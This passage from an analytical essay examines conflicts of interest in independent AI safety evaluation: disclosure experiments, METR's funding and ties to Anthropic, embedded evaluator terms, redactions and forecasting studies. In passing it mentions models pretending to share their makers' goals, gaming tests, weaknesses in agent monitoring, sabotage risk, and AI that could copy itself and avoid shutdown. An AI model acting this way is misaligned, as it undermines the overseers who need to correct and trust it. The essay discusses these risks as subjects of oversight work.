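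| Joint studies by opponents | One-sided choice of questions and evidence | Evidence that neither side can get |

### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosure takes little effort, and journals and companies use it more than any other measure on this list. It works only if readers discount a conflicted author's claims by about the right amount, and if admitting the conflict doesn't make authors behave worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both assumptions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), using an experiment with jars of coins.

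In one experiment, one student saw jars of money briefly from a distance, guessed how much each held, and earned more for accurate guesses. A second student, who had examined the jars up close, advised the first. The researchers paid some advisers more when the guess was accurate and others more when it was high. They told only some of the guessers that their adviser would gain from a high guess.

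| What the adviser gained from | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, which the guesser didn't know | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, which the guesser knew | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the guessers warier. On average, they guessed $6.02 below the advice, compared with $3.35 when they didn't know about the conflict. But the advice had risen by $4, so their guesses were still $1.33 higher. They also guessed less accurately and earned less than people who didn't know about the conflict.

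Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount what they said. They may also have felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. Cain and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2011 with estimates of house prices. They also found evidence for the second explanation, because people considered biased advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

Later experiments found another harm from disclosure, and a benefit. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) reported that disclosure made people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private, as most readers of a research paper do. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and found that those who would have to disclose it often declined. An AI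 researcher who must list their shares in every paper might similarly decide to sell them.

The jar experiment is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but it doesn't show that AI researchers write more biased papers after declaring their shares. Its advisers were students who were advising strangers and had no reputation to protect.

Most disclosures name a funder or an employer and leave readers to work out why it matters. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published in July, includes a much more detailed one. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which tests the security of AI companies, and two of them co-founded it and own equity. Gekker and colleagues state that several of their recommendations, such as protocols for auditing AI companies, could expand the market for Irregular's services, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews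 and workshop used to produce the rankings. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the disclosure lists the recommendations that could help that company.

This detail lets a reader check how far the advice overlaps with the authors' interests. Five of the ten top-ranked priorities match recommendations that the disclosure links to one of the two companies. That could be bias, but people also start companies to work on problems they already consider important, and the rankings drew on more than 20 outside leaders and experts. The disclosure does not discuss Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that employs another author, although the first page lists it.

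RAND, the research organisation where several of the authors work, gave the paper's peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them whether the method could have favoured the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Gekker and colleagues justify this by citing research that reviewers look harder at a paper when they know about its authors' conflicts. But in the largest trial that I know of, Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly varied whether 838 reviewers at a medical journal saw the authors' disclosures, and the two groups rated the manuscripts about equally. RAND's approach may still work better, because its reviewers had specific questions to answer. In the lawsuit experiments, a specific task reduced bias where a general warning had not.

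### Removing the stake or changing who pays

Selling shares, or never accepting them, removes a conflict of interest, while disclosing them only tells people about it. The objections to denying shares to a company's own safety staff are much weaker for outside evaluators, who don't need to own shares in the companies they assess.

Evaluators differ on whether to accept fees from AI companies. METR takes no money from them, while Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, generally charges the market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo refuses pay that depends on the result and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

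Apollo's rules stop a company from buying a particular result, but an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to please the company. METR avoids that problem by relying on donors for funding. Both evaluators still need the company's permission to access its models.

A shared fund could pay evaluators without letting AI companies choose them. For example, each company could pay a fee based on its spending on computers, and an independent board could assign the evaluators. The best evidence for this kind of system comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements.

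Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new rules, they were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, they could not isolate the effect of the central fund. The repeat measurements may also be hard to copy in AI, because two honest teams may disagree about whether a model would resist human control, while a second team can simply test the same chimney again.

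### METR's ties to AI companies

METR has studied models from all the leading American companies, so people have debated its independence in more detail than any other evaluator's. It did not originally present itself as a watchdog. In an earlier statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that its work on GPT-4 and Claude had been informal pilots and should not be considered audits.

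METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It names many donors, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*.

AI companies give METR free access to their models. METR needs some of this to evaluate the models, but it also uses free access for its own research and engineering, which saves it money. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder listed free access among the group's conflicting incentives.

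The same post, apparently from 2025, said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* says METR can no longer accept any donation made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. The change came before an expected wave of donations from Anthropic's staff.

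Despite the ban, Anthropic employees' money may still reach METR indirectly. METR's donors include the Astralis Foundation and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, and both organizations may also advise Anthropic's donors. An Anthropic employee could give to a pooled fund whose managers then independently chose to support METR. The rule on METR's donation page does not mention this case.

METR has also disclosed non-financial ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR said that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees.

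In early 2026 METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human permission. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good relations with companies influenced the project's design and some judgement calls. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider very relevant. The companies could not block the report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

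This admission is more informative than most conflict-of-interest statements because it shows which way the report may be biased. Readers might reasonably assume that the companies looked slightly worse than the report suggests.

### The September 2026 allegations

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic. Two days later the writer Kevin Bass called for Congress to investigate. In a post on X, Bass (2026) argued that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success. He wrote that Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, held more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock and was the main funder of a network of organisations around METR, and that these organisations could not afford to let Anthropic fail. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll", he concluded. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog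 conflicted* reported that the post drew nearly 5 million views, but did not verify its claims.

Some of the links are well documented. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, and Moskovitz later confirmed that their shares are "entirely in our foundation". Good Ventures is the founding partner of Coefficient Giving. Under its old name, Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began before becoming independent in 2023. Gyges adds that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded.

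The size of the stake is less certain. Forbes estimated that it was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. Bass therefore seems to have treated an upper limit as a minimum. He also wrote that the shares made up most of the foundation's portfolio. The foundation's latest tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets but does not name Anthropic, so this can't be confirmed from it. The filing is also older than the valuation, so dividing $7.7 billion by $10.1 billion would be misleading. If the filing counted the stake at $500 million, Forbes's estimate for 2025, and nothing else changed, the foundation's assets would have grown to $17.3 billion and the stake would be about 45% of them.

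The claim about the payroll is wrong, since METR takes no payment from Anthropic. METR could still have an incentive to go easy on Anthropic to protect a donor's wealth, but a rough calculation suggests that this incentive is small. The $10 million from RAND would be about 14% of METR's $71 million in recent commitments. If half of Coefficient Giving's money depended on Anthropic shares, and those shares became worthless, METR might lose about 7% of those commitments. The true figure could be higher if other donors also hold Anthropic shares. But METR could lose much more if it became known for protecting a company it assesses.

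Moskovitz replied to Bass that he and Tuna got no personal benefit from the shares. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Both replies were accurate, but neither rules out an indirect interest, because a foundation can give away more when its shares rise. METR states in its conflict-of-interest policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it seeks broad and independent funding.

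METR's published work is also evidence. In March 2026, it reported several new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic used to monitor its own AI agents. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR said the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in its AI research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says the models might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold.

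A captive evaluator would be unlikely to publish all this. The November findings are weaker evidence of independence than the March ones, though, because investors might welcome news that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, but not news of weaknesses in its monitoring.

### Gyges's case against METR as a check

Two days after Bass, Gyges made a better argument, which would hold even if Moskovitz sold every share. It starts from METR's own statement about social ties. Accountants generally can't audit people they have dated or lived with, and Gyges believes that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under a similar rule. Gyges also points out that Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient Giving.

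In the essay, Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving gave money to RAND on the understanding that some of it would reach METR, but admits there is no proof. Gyges is less careful in accusing Dario Amodei of lying when he compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The essay offers no evidence about what Amodei believed, and Anthropic accepts that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

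Gyges also argues that METR's roughly 35 employees could not even keep a record of what a company with thousands of staff is doing. They could still check specific claims, such as whether a monitoring system works, because that takes far fewer people.

The objection that METR has no real power is much harder to answer. A bank can't tell its supervisor to leave, but METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A team of strangers with no links to effective altruism would also need an invitation.

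Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. The review would cost little and would help whichever side is right. Replacing METR would be difficult, because people who can tell when a model is gaming a test have often worked at AI companies or know people there.

### The terms companies offer

In October 2026 Anthropic set out four conditions for a good evaluator. Evaluators need enough expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to share its makers' goals. They should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). They need to know how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work, and they must be free to publish what they find (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una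 ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

Anthropic then described three levels of access. At the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Groups at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. The highest level adds access like an employee's, and only METR has it. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of its designs because evaluators may also work for its rivals. The six METR staff can't share what they learn even with colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

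Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers published.

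The companies still choose who reviews them, and Anthropic pays one of its evaluators. In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic also said in the announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither existed yet (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

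The fees probably won't make Accenture dependent on Anthropic. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would add $200 million a year, or about 0.3%, to Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be the bigger conflict. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic says the two companies are partners in selling Claude to banks, health companies and governments. A report that Claude was unsafe could embarrass Accenture consultants who had just recommended it to a client.

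OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire let each assessor publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can ask for delays and redactions, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | What the company can hold back | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of four companies, early 2026 | METR's donors | Any of its non-public information, but not the report | Each company, without telling the public |
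| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR's donors | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand | Anthropic |
| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled; publication rights are more limited than METR's | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors | METR's donors pay METR; Apollo normally charges for its work | Confidential information, and it can ask for delays | OpenAI |

The last column barely changes, whoever pays. An evaluator that refuses fees has no income to lose, but it can still lose access. Anthropic announced an agreement with METR in September that was for only eight weeks, according to Protos, so METR needs the company's goodwill to continue. METR has some protection because throwing out a well-known evaluator would embarrass a company. But a company could let an agreement lapse and blame a lack of time.

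Redactions can also make it hard for the public to use an evaluator's work. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a broader power than the October terms allow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was at least allowed to disclose this, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

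Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could also help others speed up, which would make the risks worse. Both reasons are plausible, but a company with something to hide could also give them, so someone who has seen the redacted material has to judge whether they justify the redactions. METR had done this in March for a different document, Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted version and assessed the company's reasons for each kind of redaction (METR, 2026).

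### Scored forecasts and joint studies

Forecasters need less access than evaluators, so they can use other safeguards. Scoring their predictions gives them a reason to check the assumptions they borrow from companies. Scoring works best when they publish probabilities in advance and can't quietly drop the questions they got wrong. However, a prize of a few thousand dollars does little to offset the financial incentive of holding shares worth millions.

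People who disagree can also design a study together and agree beforehand on which results would count for each side. Neither side can then choose only the evidence it likes, and each has a motive to look for flaws the other would miss. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI, and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

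The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other, even after weeks of discussion. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

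This is disappointing for anyone who hoped that discussion would settle the matter, but it also makes it less likely that ignorance or bad faith alone explains the disagreement. One of the questions the groups found most useful was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both sides would have to trust the evaluator for its answer to change their minds.
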